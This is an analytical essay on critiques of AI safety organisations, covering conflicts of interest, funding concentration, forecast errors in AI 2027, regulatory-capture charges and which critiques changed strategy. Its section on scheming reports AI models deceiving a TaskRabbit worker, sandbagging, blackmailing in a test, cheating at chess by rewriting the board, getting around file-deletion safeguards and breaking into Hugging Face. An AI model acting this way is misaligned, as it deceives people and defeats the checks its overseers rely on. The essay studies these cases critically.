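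Hendrycks did have a conflict of interest, because he held shares in Gray Swan while supporting SB 1047. The company launched publicly two months after the state Senate passed the bill, so senators could not easily have known about his stake when they voted. But he had organised the public statement on extinction risk in 2023, and he kept supporting the bill after giving up the shares, which suggests that they were not the reason for his position.

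### Karnofsky and Anthropic

Open Philanthropy disclosed in its 2017 announcement of the OpenAI grant that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived with her brother Dario, who worked at OpenAI. Hoffman found this worrying, though he wrote that nepotism was not his main objection. By 2023 Daniela Amodei was president of Anthropic and married to Karnofsky. In a July 2023 interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky mentioned the marriage before arguing that a successful and careful AI company could do a lot of good, and told listeners to "take that for what it's worth". He also said such a company could do a lot of harm. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025.

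A critic therefore can't fairly say that he hid the tie. It is unclear whether the tie affected his judgement. In 2017, four years before Anthropic existed, he already believed in working with a leading lab, so Anthropic's shares can't have created that belief. But he was already close to the Amodeis then, and there is no earlier decision about a lab to compare with his view in 2017.

Disclosing a financial interest also doesn't reduce it. At the listing price, the seven founders' shares were worth about $140 billion, or an average of $20 billion per founder. If Daniela Amodei's holding is average and she gives away 80% of it, she will still have about $4 billion.

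Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, Coefficient's main donors, did more than disclose their financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz invested in the company in 2021 and told Politico in 2023 that any returns would go to philanthropy. Pollard reports that in 2025 the couple moved their stake into a nonprofit they have not named. They no longer stand to profit personally, but their philanthropy may have more to spend if Anthropic's share price rises.

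### Why disclosure is easier to fix

An organisation can fix a disclosure problem by itself, often in a sentence. Berger disclosed in a footnote to his 2025 letter that his wife had just joined the staff of MATS. Selling shares or leaving a board is harder, but one person can still do it in a week. Everyone can see whether they have, so an organisation that refuses looks as if it has something to hide.

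Concentration of funding is hard to end. If Coefficient gave less, its share would fall, but the field would have less money, and critics of this concentration rarely have hundreds of millions of dollars to give themselves. Many of Coefficient's grantees want most of their money to come from other funders, but its own grantmaker admits that such money is scarcer. METR can turn down donations because enough other people want to support it, whereas a new group with one interested funder usually can't.

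Moskovitz and Tuna could make grant decisions less concentrated without giving less, by letting people outside Coefficient choose more of the grants. They have started to do this on a small scale. Moskovitz is one of the first donors to Lightcone Commons, a fund that Oliver Habryka announced in 2026 and that chooses grants through its own process. The *AI safety funder bulletin* expects the fund to give $20 million in 2026, 2% of Coefficient's expected total.

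## Checking claims of exaggeration and hidden motives

People who complain about the field's funding often agree that advanced AI could be dangerous. Other critics doubt this or distrust the people who say it. Some argue that safety organisations exaggerate how dangerous AI is or how fast it is improving. Others say that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI already does, or that companies warn of danger to get rules that suit them (regulatory capture).

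### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel, who was building an open-source AI system called OpenCog, published a detailed critique of the Singularity Institute in 2010. He was barely an outsider, since the institute had helped pay for OpenCog in 2008, he had held the title of its director of research, and he was still an adviser. His essay appears on the website of the IEET, an emerging-technology think tank.

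Goertzel agreed that AI could wipe out humanity. He objected to a stronger claim, which he called the "Scary Idea": that anyone who builds advanced AI without something like a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race. He had never found a clear argument for this, so he put one together from four premises:

- A mind chosen at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
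- Human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values would soon drift away from them.
- Once an AI is intelligent enough, it will probably improve itself too fast for anyone to stop it (a "hard takeoff").
- A hard takeoff that starts from an unproven design will probably end badly.

Goertzel found the first premise reasonably plausible and doubted the others. If someone gives the first an 80% chance, and each of the others a 50% chance if the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is 10%. That fits Goertzel's point that the outcome is far from "highly likely", but a 10% chance of extinction would still justify a great deal of caution.

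Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AI safe, partly because nobody can define "safety" precisely enough. He wanted researchers to build limited systems first, such as robot maids and artificial toddlers, and study their behaviour. Humanity could then decide together whether to go further.

He was right that AI would advance gradually, at least so far, and that researchers would learn about it mainly from experiments. No frontier lab has a proof that its models are safe. But the experiments have not produced the solid theory of AI ethics that he expected to guide the next step, and a few companies are taking that step without a collective decision. His doubts about a hard takeoff are still untested. He thought one was very unlikely until an AI had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and AI is much closer to that point now than it was in 2010.

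One of his supporting arguments looks weaker now. He named Nick Bostrom among the well-informed thinkers who did not accept the Scary Idea. Four years later Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, whose message Karnofsky found very similar to the institute's.

The institute's managers treated Goertzel with respect. In January 2012 its director began a public exchange with him, published as a dialogue that opens with a list of points they agreed on (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). Some of the institute's supporters had been much ruder. One commenter had told Goertzel that going ahead without being certain of safety amounted to "committing the Holocaust". The institute replied to his arguments but kept looking for a theory of safe AI.

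### The arithmetic behind AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, along with forecasts and code to support it. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. In June a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, about the forecast of when AI will become a "superhuman coder".

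The forecasters started from measurements by METR. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a person an hour. In the forecast, the horizon was 15 minutes in early 2025 and took 4.5 months to double. On one curve, every later doubling also took 4.5 months. On the other, each took 10% less time than the one before, so the time needed for *n* doublings was

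4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

This never exceeds 45 months, however large *n* becomes, so the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whatever its starting value. The forecasters disagreed about the time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work, and Eli Lifland chose ten years. The table assumes 2,000 working hours a year and leaves out any help that AI gives to AI research.

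| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months if doublings take equally long | Months if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 10 years of work | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | 45 |

Lifland's requirement is 80 times as strict as Jurkovic's, but on the accelerating curve it delays the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder by only eight months. The choice of curve affects the forecast far more than the evidence about what AI can do today. A Reddit user showed this by cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave a median date of 2035.

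The forecasters gave the accelerating curve about 40% of the weight and did not explain their choice of 10%. METR's data contained only 11 points, and titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them about equally well. One implied an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other a horizon of a few months.

titotal also found that a graph the team had shared widely did not come from its model. In a second method, the write-up showed a curve fitted to scores on a benchmark, but the code used dates that the forecasters had estimated themselves.

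The team thanked titotal, paid a $500 bounty for the errors, dropped one of its arguments and agreed to correct the graph. *The practical value of flawed models*, a sympathetic response to titotal, says that an updated model Lifland had released shortly before the critique reduced some of the problems. The forecasters still thought superhuman coders by the end of 2027 were a serious possibility, and they argued that any such forecast has to rely partly on judgement. titotal also corrected a mistaken claim that the write-up left out an important estimate. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* praised the substance of the critique but complained about the word "bad" in its title.

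The evidence supports titotal's main criticisms of the method, and the team changed a practice because of them. It is less clear that the forecast itself was bad. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had moved at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, and in July they raised the figure to about 75%. AI's coding horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the real model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the faulty graph. Anyone who relied on the graph would have thought AI was far behind a forecast that it was matching.

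titotal had at first planned to ignore the project and wait for its predictions to fail. They have been too fast, but not by much. A model with arbitrary parts can still give a reasonable answer if the people choosing the numbers have good judgement. In that case, readers should trust the forecast only as much as they trust the forecasters, and the equations add little.

### How fast AI has moved

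A fairer test of whether the field exaggerates the speed of AI progress is to compare many people's forecasts with what happened. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd did this for the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Many of the forecasts came from a panel that had recorded its members' predictions in advance.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
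|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd, who expected more than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

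AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous maths problems) was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Todd had a reason to welcome this result, because critics had accused Todd's March 2025 article on the chance of human-level AI by 2030 of repeating company hype. But Todd also acknowledged that a personal forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 might be too high, though the result was still likely to fall within the range Todd had given. Some progress was slower than forecast. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% by the middle of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the best model reached 74.5%. Most forecasters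 were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

The evidence from these 18 months does not support the claim that people worried about AI exaggerate its speed. *AI 2027* predicted progress that was too fast, but Todd still counted it among the most accurate forecasts, because most of the others were too slow by a wider margin.

### Scheming and the talking apes

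Rapid progress means that powerful AI could arrive sooner, but it doesn't show that such an AI would be dangerous. Much of the evidence on danger comes from experiments on "scheming", which is when a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argued that this research was repeating the mistakes of scientists who tried to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, so they had no obvious interest in playing those risks down.

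The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would learn sign language. When he recorded and counted all of Nim's signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. Earlier researchers had collected their apes' most impressive moments without asking how often such combinations would come up by chance.

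Summerfield and his colleagues found similar faults in research on AI. In a famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. But a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the browsing for the model. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, the model unsurprisingly gave wrong answers because the researchers had told it to. In another experiment, a model blackmailed an employee over an affair, but the researchers had written the scenario so that the model had no other way to reach its goal.

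They also suspected that sinister cover stories made ordinary confusion look like rebellion. If researchers tell a model to finish its task no matter what and also to shut itself down, it will sometimes keep working. A model told to recommend one dessert and given information that another is better might waver in the same way, and nobody would call that a threat to humanity.

They did not claim that scheming was impossible, or even unlikely, in future models. They accepted that OpenAI's o3 had cheated at chess by rewriting the board in 74% of games, but objected that the researchers also counted unexpected moves as cheating, when some could have been bad moves.

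A researcher who had helped run several of the criticised experiments welcomed the paper and agreed that the field needed better controls. His main defence was that experiments have different purposes. To find out how often models blackmail people in ordinary use, researchers need a realistic setting and a comparison group. To disprove the claim that a model always follows its rules, they need only one failure, however contrived. That is a good defence of the blackmail experiment only if people don't cite the experiment as evidence of how models normally behave. He also defended words such as "pretend" and "believe", arguing that even if a model is only playing a character, users have to deal with that character.

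In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) tried to answer the complaint about artificial settings. They searched 183,420 transcripts posted on X and found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 that involved scheming or related behaviour. In some, coding agents got around safeguards against deleting files, and users lost important work. None was catastrophic.

The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. Greater public interest doesn't explain the whole increase, but people were also giving agents more work, which created more chances for something to go wrong. The 698 incidents include cases in which a model disobeyed openly. People also post the strangest things their chatbots do, so the study shows that such behaviour happens outside laboratories but not how common it is.

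The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is stronger evidence because OpenAI's agents broke into a real company's systems, so critics can no longer say that models misbehave only in invented scenarios. It is still unclear whether a much more capable AI would stick to a harmful goal for long, hide it from people looking for it, and defeat their attempts to stop it. Controlled tests could show whether unprompted scheming becomes more or less common as models improve. But models are getting better at recognising tests, so a good result could mean either that a model is safe or that it recognised the test.

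### Whether talk of extinction hides present harm

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the social harms of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres think the field's whole aim is wrong. In a 2024 paper, they traced the pursuit of human-level AI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They grouped the beliefs behind this pursuit, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, under the acronym TESCREAL. They argued that builders of such AI harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while using the language of "safety" to avoid accountability.

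Their best argument doesn't depend on that history. Engineers can write safety tests for a system with a defined task, such as reading X-rays, but nobody can list every way a system meant to do any task might go wrong. Gebru and Torres concluded that researchers should build only systems with defined tasks. Open Philanthropy's staff had noticed the same difficulty when they compared AI to a bridge, but they chose to fund research on making general systems safe.

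The argument from history is weaker because an idea's origins can't show whether AI is dangerous, though they can help a reader decide which prejudices to look for. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan also asked whether a label for such a loose group of beliefs explains anything.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said that ever since its first safety policy, Anthropic had concentrated on possible catastrophes and neglected harm from existing products, including ordinary chatbot errors. Criminals had used Claude for fraud and, according to security researchers, to steal data from the Mexican government. She is right that the Responsible Scaling Policy concentrates on catastrophes. But Anthropic bans fraud and hacking in a separate usage policy, so the narrow scope of one document doesn't prove neglect.

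Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, argued that extinction is also a more comfortable subject for the companies. A company can discuss a hypothetical disaster without admitting that it has hurt anyone. ABC News listed the topics that talk of extinction displaces, including the environmental effects of data centres and mass surveillance with AI.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one version of the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They showed people different kinds of news about AI and then asked what worried them. Warnings of catastrophe did not make people less concerned about present harms, which they consistently considered more pressing. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, whose author takes extinction risk seriously, reports that the experiments had 10,800 participants. It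 also points out that Hoes called such warnings "sci-fi doom" when announcing the results, so any bias she had was probably against the people her findings helped. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn’t be ‘either-or’".

Safety campaigners may have a practical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that warnings of extinction had not kept people mobilised for long, and that people become more concerned when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

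The evidence doesn't support the distraction argument as a claim about public opinion. But critics are often more worried about lawmakers and companies, who have limited time, whereas a survey respondent can be concerned about many risks at once. A senator's office with one adviser on AI can't study everything, and that adviser's interests will affect what it studies. A better test would compare the number of hearings, bills and regulators' staff before and after extinction became a popular subject in 2023. No one has yet done this convincingly, so the claim about policy is undecided.

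The critics have changed the vocabulary of the debate more than they have changed the companies' plans. No frontier lab has given up general AI for the narrow systems that Gebru and Torres recommend.

### Who would pay for the rules

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture and of damaging start-ups by encouraging states to regulate AI. A week later Amodei (2025) replied, without naming him, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so hurting them would make no sense. Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, but the bill exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.

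The companies' positions on particular measures are better evidence than either man's description of Anthropic's motives.

| Measure | Anthropic | Other companies | Who would bear most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Musk supported it | Developers spending over $100 million to train a model |
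| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Opposed it | OpenAI had asked for relief from state rules | People whom state laws would have protected |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Supported it | OpenAI wanted compliance with federal or European rules to count instead | Developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Limits on selling advanced chips to China | Supported them | Nvidia opposed them | Nvidia and Chinese developers |

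OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate large models, and the governor vetoed it. If such rules mainly protected the biggest companies from small rivals, these companies should have welcomed the bill. OpenAI's record fits a simpler motive, avoiding costly rules. Altman called for licences in 2023, when no one had written a law that would have required them.

The charge also fits SB 53 poorly, at least for start-ups. The law's exemption for smaller companies is slightly less complete than Amodei suggested, because those that train a model of frontier size still have some reporting duties, but few start-ups can afford to train one. The law could still favour Anthropic over medium-sized rivals. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take 1% of revenue from a company just above the threshold, but about 0.07% from Anthropic, whose annualised revenue was then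 $7 billion. Anthropic had also been publishing a safety policy since 2023, so the law required less new work from it than from a developer without one.

The charge of self-interest best fits Anthropic's position on chips. Amodei argued that selling advanced chips to China would help the Chinese Communist Party win the AI race. Restricting those sales would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, at Nvidia's expense. But Anthropic also gave up revenue by refusing to sell its own services to companies controlled from China.

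In December 2026, Sacks repeated the charge about Amodei's plan for slowing down AI. The proposed rules would apply to Anthropic as well as its rivals, but a leading company has the most to gain from rules that make overtaking harder. The charge had also become more credible since 2025, because even people who want strict regulation had objected to Anthropic's leaked draft bill.

Sacks's claim is partly right. Anthropic helps write the rules it would have to follow, and some of those rules would give it an advantage. But the evidence does not support the claim that it used SB 53 to crush start-ups. It is unclear whether Anthropic's leaders care more about safety or market share, and they may not know themselves.

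### When a selfish motive matters

Proving that a company has a selfish motive for supporting a law explains its lobbying, but it doesn't show whether the law is good. A company that makes smoke alarms would profit from a law requiring them in every home, and the law may still save lives. Likewise, Anthropic could want SB 53 for entirely commercial reasons or entirely selfless ones, and neither would show whether the law is useful.

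Motives matter more when the public has to take a company's word for something. If Anthropic would warn about its models whether or not they were dangerous, its warnings are not evidence of danger, and lawmakers should listen to people who gain less from being believed. Bengio and Hinton have less to gain, although Bengio also raises money for his own laboratory. The same caution applies to Sacks, a venture capitalist, because investors in start-ups often do better when regulation is light, but this doesn't make him wrong about Anthropic.

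A suspicious reader should check the details of a bill, particularly its exemptions, who chooses the auditors, and whether a company could comply without changing what it does. Critics of Anthropic's draft bill did this, and Amodei conceded some of their points. Anthropic responded to Sacks's broader accusation only by defending its record, and it continued to support regulation.

Sacks had more success inside the government, where his view was already popular. President Trump has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX" meant to help China. Despite his access, Sacks could not rely on Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI laws from a larger bill, which left California free to pass SB 53 two months later.

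## What separated critiques that changed strategy from those that were dismissed

David Sacks's criticism of Anthropic changed nothing at the company, even though he advised the president. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who had copies of some of OpenAI's contracts with former staff, got the company to release the staff from those contracts within six days. The table compares these two critiques with 18 others, with one claim per row. In the last column, "main cause" means the organisation would probably not have acted when it did without the critique, and "contributed" means other pressures also mattered a great deal.

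| Year | Critic | Claim | Verdict | Response | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Goertzel | Advanced AI without a safety proof need not be fatal | Undecided | Answered in words only | No change |
| 2012 | Karnofsky | The Singularity Institute's activities did not serve its goals | Partly borne out | Changed strategy | Little; managers had begun already |
| 2012 | Karnofsky | Very powerful AI will be a tool by default | Not borne out | Answered in words only | No change |
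| 2015 | Alexander | OpenAI's openness would let careless developers set the pace | Undecided | Changed strategy | Little; competition and money |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI's mathematics has little potential to reduce risk | Partly borne out | Answered in words only | No change |
| 2017 | Hoffman | Open Philanthropy is helping OpenAI intensify the race | Partly borne out | Answered in words only | No change |
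| 2019 | Anandkumar | OpenAI exaggerates the danger of GPT-2 | Partly borne out | Changed a practice | Little; a review was planned |
| 2020 | Hao | OpenAI is becoming secretive | Borne out | Answered in words only | No change |
| 2023 | Habryka | Human-feedback training helped capability more than safety | Undecided | Answered in words only | No change |
| 2023 | Omega | Redwood Research grew too fast | Borne out | Changed a practice | Little; reforms were under way |
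| 2023 | Segerie | Interpretability will not deliver most of what it promises | Partly borne out | Changed strategy (DeepMind's team) | Little; the team's own experiments |
| 2023 | Politico | A funder's hidden network shapes AI policy | Partly borne out | Changed a practice | Contributed to one resignation |
| 2023 | Several critics | Anthropic's pledge to pause will not hold | Borne out | Answered in words only | No change |
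| 2024 | Piper | OpenAI's exit papers silence former staff | Borne out | Changed a practice | Main cause |
| 2024 | Pirate Wires | Hendrycks could profit from a bill he backed | Borne out | Changed a practice | Main cause |
| 2025 | An Epoch AI contractor | Epoch hid OpenAI's funding from its mathematicians | Borne out | Changed a practice | Main cause |
| 2025 | Former OpenAI staff and others | OpenAI will drop its promises about its structure | Partly borne out | Changed strategy | Contributed, with two attorneys general |
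| 2025 | titotal | The *AI 2027* timeline model is badly built | Borne out | Changed a practice | Main cause |
| 2025 | Sacks | Anthropic uses fear to get rules that suit it | Partly borne out | Answered in words only | No change |
| 2026 | Signers of *The MisAnthropic Statement* | Anthropic quietly weakened its pledges and is not safe | Partly borne out | Did not answer | A later training delay was probably already planned |

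### How often being right led to change

| Verdict | Claims | Changed strategy | Changed a practice | No change | Critique caused or contributed to a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borne out | 7 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Partly borne out | 9 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Not borne out or undecided | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 6 |

Organisations changed something after five of the seven claims that proved correct, but after only one of the four that were wrong or undecided. That one change was OpenAI's turn to secrecy, which had other causes. None of these organisations seems to have changed course because of a mistaken critique.

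No claim that was fully borne out led to a change of strategy, partly because claims about strategy are harder to verify. Claims about what to research or whether to build powerful AI depend on guesses about the future, so they tend to be judged partly borne out or undecided. Claims about contracts, shareholdings and computer code can be checked directly, so they tend to get a clear verdict, but an organisation can usually fix such problems without rethinking its purpose.

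Critics caused or contributed to five of the seven changes of practice, but only one of the four changes of strategy. That one was OpenAI's decision to keep its nonprofit in control, which two state officials had the power to force. The organisations had their own reasons for the other three. None of the 20 critiques clearly changed an organisation's strategy by argument alone.

Karnofsky, who wrote the 2012 critique, made the biggest change of strategy that followed it. He came to believe in the danger from AI and led the funder that paid for much of the field.

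### Seven possible explanations

Critics who controlled something an organisation needed did not always do better than those who didn't. Open Philanthropy offered MIRI money while doubting its research, but had little success in changing MIRI's agenda. Open Philanthropy's leverage was weak, because in 2016 it wrote that there was a "strong chance" it would renew the grant the next year, and MIRI already had at least $2.4 million in reserve, more than a year's spending. Legal power worked better in the dispute over OpenAI's structure, although the critics had none themselves and had to persuade officials who did. Piper had no formal power either, but OpenAI's current employees could see that the terms she reported on might one day apply to them. An anonymous blogger got results from the *AI 2027* team, and a contractor got results from Epoch, both with much less leverage.

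Critiques based on specific evidence have changed strategy more often than those without it. All four critiques that were the main cause of a change concerned specific things, namely contracts, a shareholding, an undisclosed funder and a published forecasting model. Sacks's claim about Anthropic's motives was much harder to check and led to no change. Karen Hao's well-documented report on OpenAI is the strongest counterexample, because the company became more secretive anyway.

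OpenAI would have had to give up much more to satisfy Hao than it did to satisfy Piper. Most of the other successful critiques were also easy to satisfy. Epoch only had to publish the terms of its funding, and the *AI 2027* team only had to correct its work. Hendrycks gave up shares that may have been valuable to him, but his centre lost nothing. An easy remedy is not always enough, though, since no frontier lab seems to have adopted the reporting rule that Ren and colleagues proposed in *Safetywashing*.

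If insiders already agree with a critic, change is more likely, but the critic deserves less credit for it. Redwood's managers knew they had expanded too quickly before Omega told them. Insiders who agree still won't act if they are unwilling to accept the downsides of changing. Altman privately accepted much of Hao's report without making OpenAI more open.

Sharing the organisation's aims made little difference. Open Philanthropy and Hoffman both wanted to reduce the danger from AI, and neither got the change they argued for. Politico and Pirate Wires are news outlets without that mission, yet people gave up a position or shares after their reports. Shared aims may help a critic get a serious answer. The Singularity Institute's leaders replied to Karnofsky with thousands of words, whereas Anthropic does not seem to have replied to the signers of *The MisAnthropic Statement*.

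Organisations were most resistant to critiques that threatened their reason to exist. Goertzel questioned the Singularity Institute's central argument, Open Philanthropy's reviewers doubted MIRI's main line of research, and many of Anthropic's critics think it should not be building frontier models at all. None of these organisations changed in response. DeepMind's interpretability team did abandon its most ambitious goal, but it belongs to a large company and had other useful work to move to. A small charity with one research programme would find it harder to admit that the programme is failing.

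Press coverage helped Piper, Politico and Pirate Wires, but it doesn't fully explain which critiques changed strategy. Hao also wrote for a well-known magazine, and the statement against Anthropic appeared the day before the largest share sale in history, whereas the Epoch contractor only posted on a forum.

The best single predictor of whether a critique led to change was the combination of evidence that outsiders could check and a remedy that required little sacrifice from the organisation. Five critiques had both: those by Piper, Pirate Wires, Politico, titotal and the Epoch contractor. All five caused or contributed to a change. The only other critique to do so was the campaign over OpenAI's structure, where the remedy required a large sacrifice but could be imposed by law.

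### What studies of boycotts found

Researchers who study pressure on companies give publicity a larger role than the table does. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) examined boycotts that major US newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of coverage, especially if their reputation had already declined. About 25% of the boycotts won a concession, according to Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011).

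By comparison, six of the 20 critiques in the table (30%) helped bring about a change. The two rates are close, but this could easily be a coincidence, since both samples consist of well-known cases.

Boycotts don't mainly work by reducing sales. *Do Boycotts Work?*, an article from the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, quotes King saying that a typical boycott has little effect on revenue, and reports that media attention matters more than the number of petition signatures. *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?* (Soule, 2021) gives examples of protests that did hurt sales, including a 4.7% fall after campaigns against sweatshops in the 1990s. Both can be right, because a few large campaigns may do serious damage even if the typical one does not.

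To measure the effect on investors, King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, studied 133 boycotts. Share prices move every day for many reasons, so he first estimated how each company's shares normally moved with the market, using 239 earlier days. He then calculated

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here a is the share's usual daily gain or loss when the market is flat, and b is how strongly the share follows the market. King added up the abnormal returns for the day of the announcement and the day after. If a is zero, b is 1, and the shares fall by 1.5% over those two days while the market falls by 1%, the abnormal return is −0.5%, about the average drop he found. Each later day of national coverage was associated with a further fall of about 0.7%.

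Boycotts got more media coverage when they had large, formal campaign groups, public demonstrations or celebrity supporters, but none of these affected the initial fall in the share price. Companies that ranked highly in *Fortune* magazine's list of admired firms saw their share prices fall less at first, but then attracted 4.4 times as much coverage as unranked ones. This fits the case of Anthropic, whose critics singled it out because of its reputation for safety.

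### When companies change their image instead

A company that wants bad publicity to stop can talk about its good works instead of fixing the problem. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, tested this by pairing 221 boycotted companies with 221 similar ones that were not boycotted. They counted each company's press releases about charity, the environment and other "prosocial" activities before and after the boycott. Their main estimate implies that the boycotted companies' number of such releases rose by about 58% relative to the others. Each additional newspaper article about the boycott raised the rate by 12%. The releases did not describe larger donations than before, so the companies seem to have publicised their good works more without becoming more generous.

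Amodei's October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin partly fits this pattern, since he listed nine sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety. But he also answered Calvin's points one by one and admitted some mistakes, which companies that only want to change the subject do not do.

Companies that were highly ranked and had already publicised many good works reacted less to boycotts. McDonnell and King think such companies feel protected by their image. A lab with a strong reputation for safety might likewise pay less attention to critics, though none of the 20 cases tests this cleanly.

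In a debate, King (2021) argued that pressure from social movements too often produces symbolic gestures. A study of greenwashing by Janja Brendel and colleagues gives some reason for more optimism. They collected 1,212 allegations by campaign groups that 287 listed companies had misrepresented their environmental or social conduct. The companies replied to the press in only 10% of cases, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How NGO Activism Can Move the Dial for Sustainability*. Yet their direct carbon emissions later fell by about 5% to 7% compared with those of similar companies. An organisation that ignores a critic in public may still act, which is a good reason not to treat Anthropic's silence about *The MisAnthropic Statement* as its final response.

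CUHK Business School's *How non-profits push firms to walk their green talk* reports that the same study also found a rise in emissions from the accused companies' suppliers, which suggests that some companies had moved the pollution elsewhere. Critics of AI companies should also check whether a problem has moved rather than been fixed. When OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms, for example, former staff still complained about its confidentiality agreements.

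### Choosing the moment

Campaigners often have to choose between being noticed and having influence. *NGO Activism* (Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith, 2024) studied about 2,500 campaigns against US companies. Campaigns were five to six times more common in the week of a company's annual meeting than in other weeks. Those timed for the meeting brought attention and donations but had little immediate effect, because most shareholders had already voted. Campaigns launched in the months before the meeting won more votes for environmental and social proposals, and the companies' ratings on those subjects improved afterwards.

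Their model explains why groups still choose the meeting. Leaving aside any effect on its later reputation, a group does better by campaigning early only if

B × p × g > w × (1 − v)

B is the value the group places on influence, p is the probability shareholders assign to the group being credible, and g is the influence a credible group would have. On the other side, w is the value of being seen, and v is the visibility of an early campaign when the visibility of the meeting is 1. If nobody believes in the group, p is zero and it should seek publicity. As the group becomes better known and more credible, it gains more from acting early, and in the data established groups tend to campaign earlier.

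The campaign over OpenAI's structure came early enough that the attorneys general could still stop the plan. *The MisAnthropic Statement* came out on the eve of Anthropic's listing, when attention was high but the company was already committed to selling its shares. Its purpose may have been to build support for later campaigns, which would be a sensible use of that moment.

### Leaving and complaining

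People can leave a failing organisation, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit, or complain and try to improve it, which he called voice. In later reflections, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1980), he argued that complaints are especially useful when people urgently want something that nobody yet knows how to provide. His example was day care for small children. A parent who silently takes a child elsewhere tells the staff very little about what went wrong, while one who complains can give details.

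AI safety fits this description well, because donors and governments want safe AI and nobody knows how to guarantee it. Larks explained in public why MIRI's secrecy had cost it a donation, which was more informative than not giving without explanation. But MIRI already knew about the problem and kept the policy, so good information is not always enough to change an organisation's strategy.

Hirschman also noticed that exit can fail completely when every supplier is unsatisfactory. If unhappy customers keep moving between suppliers, each supplier gains customers as fast as it loses them and may not notice any discontent. Safety researchers who move from one frontier lab to another could have the same effect. Bengio avoided this problem in October 2026 by asking researchers to leave frontier labs altogether. Departures are more informative when people explain them, as Coxon did when he left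 Anthropic.

Hirschman added that people sometimes enjoy taking part in a public cause for its own sake, so they don't always see the effort as a burden. This helps explain why critics persist for years without results, and it means their persistence is not good evidence that criticism works.

### How AI organisations differ from ordinary companies

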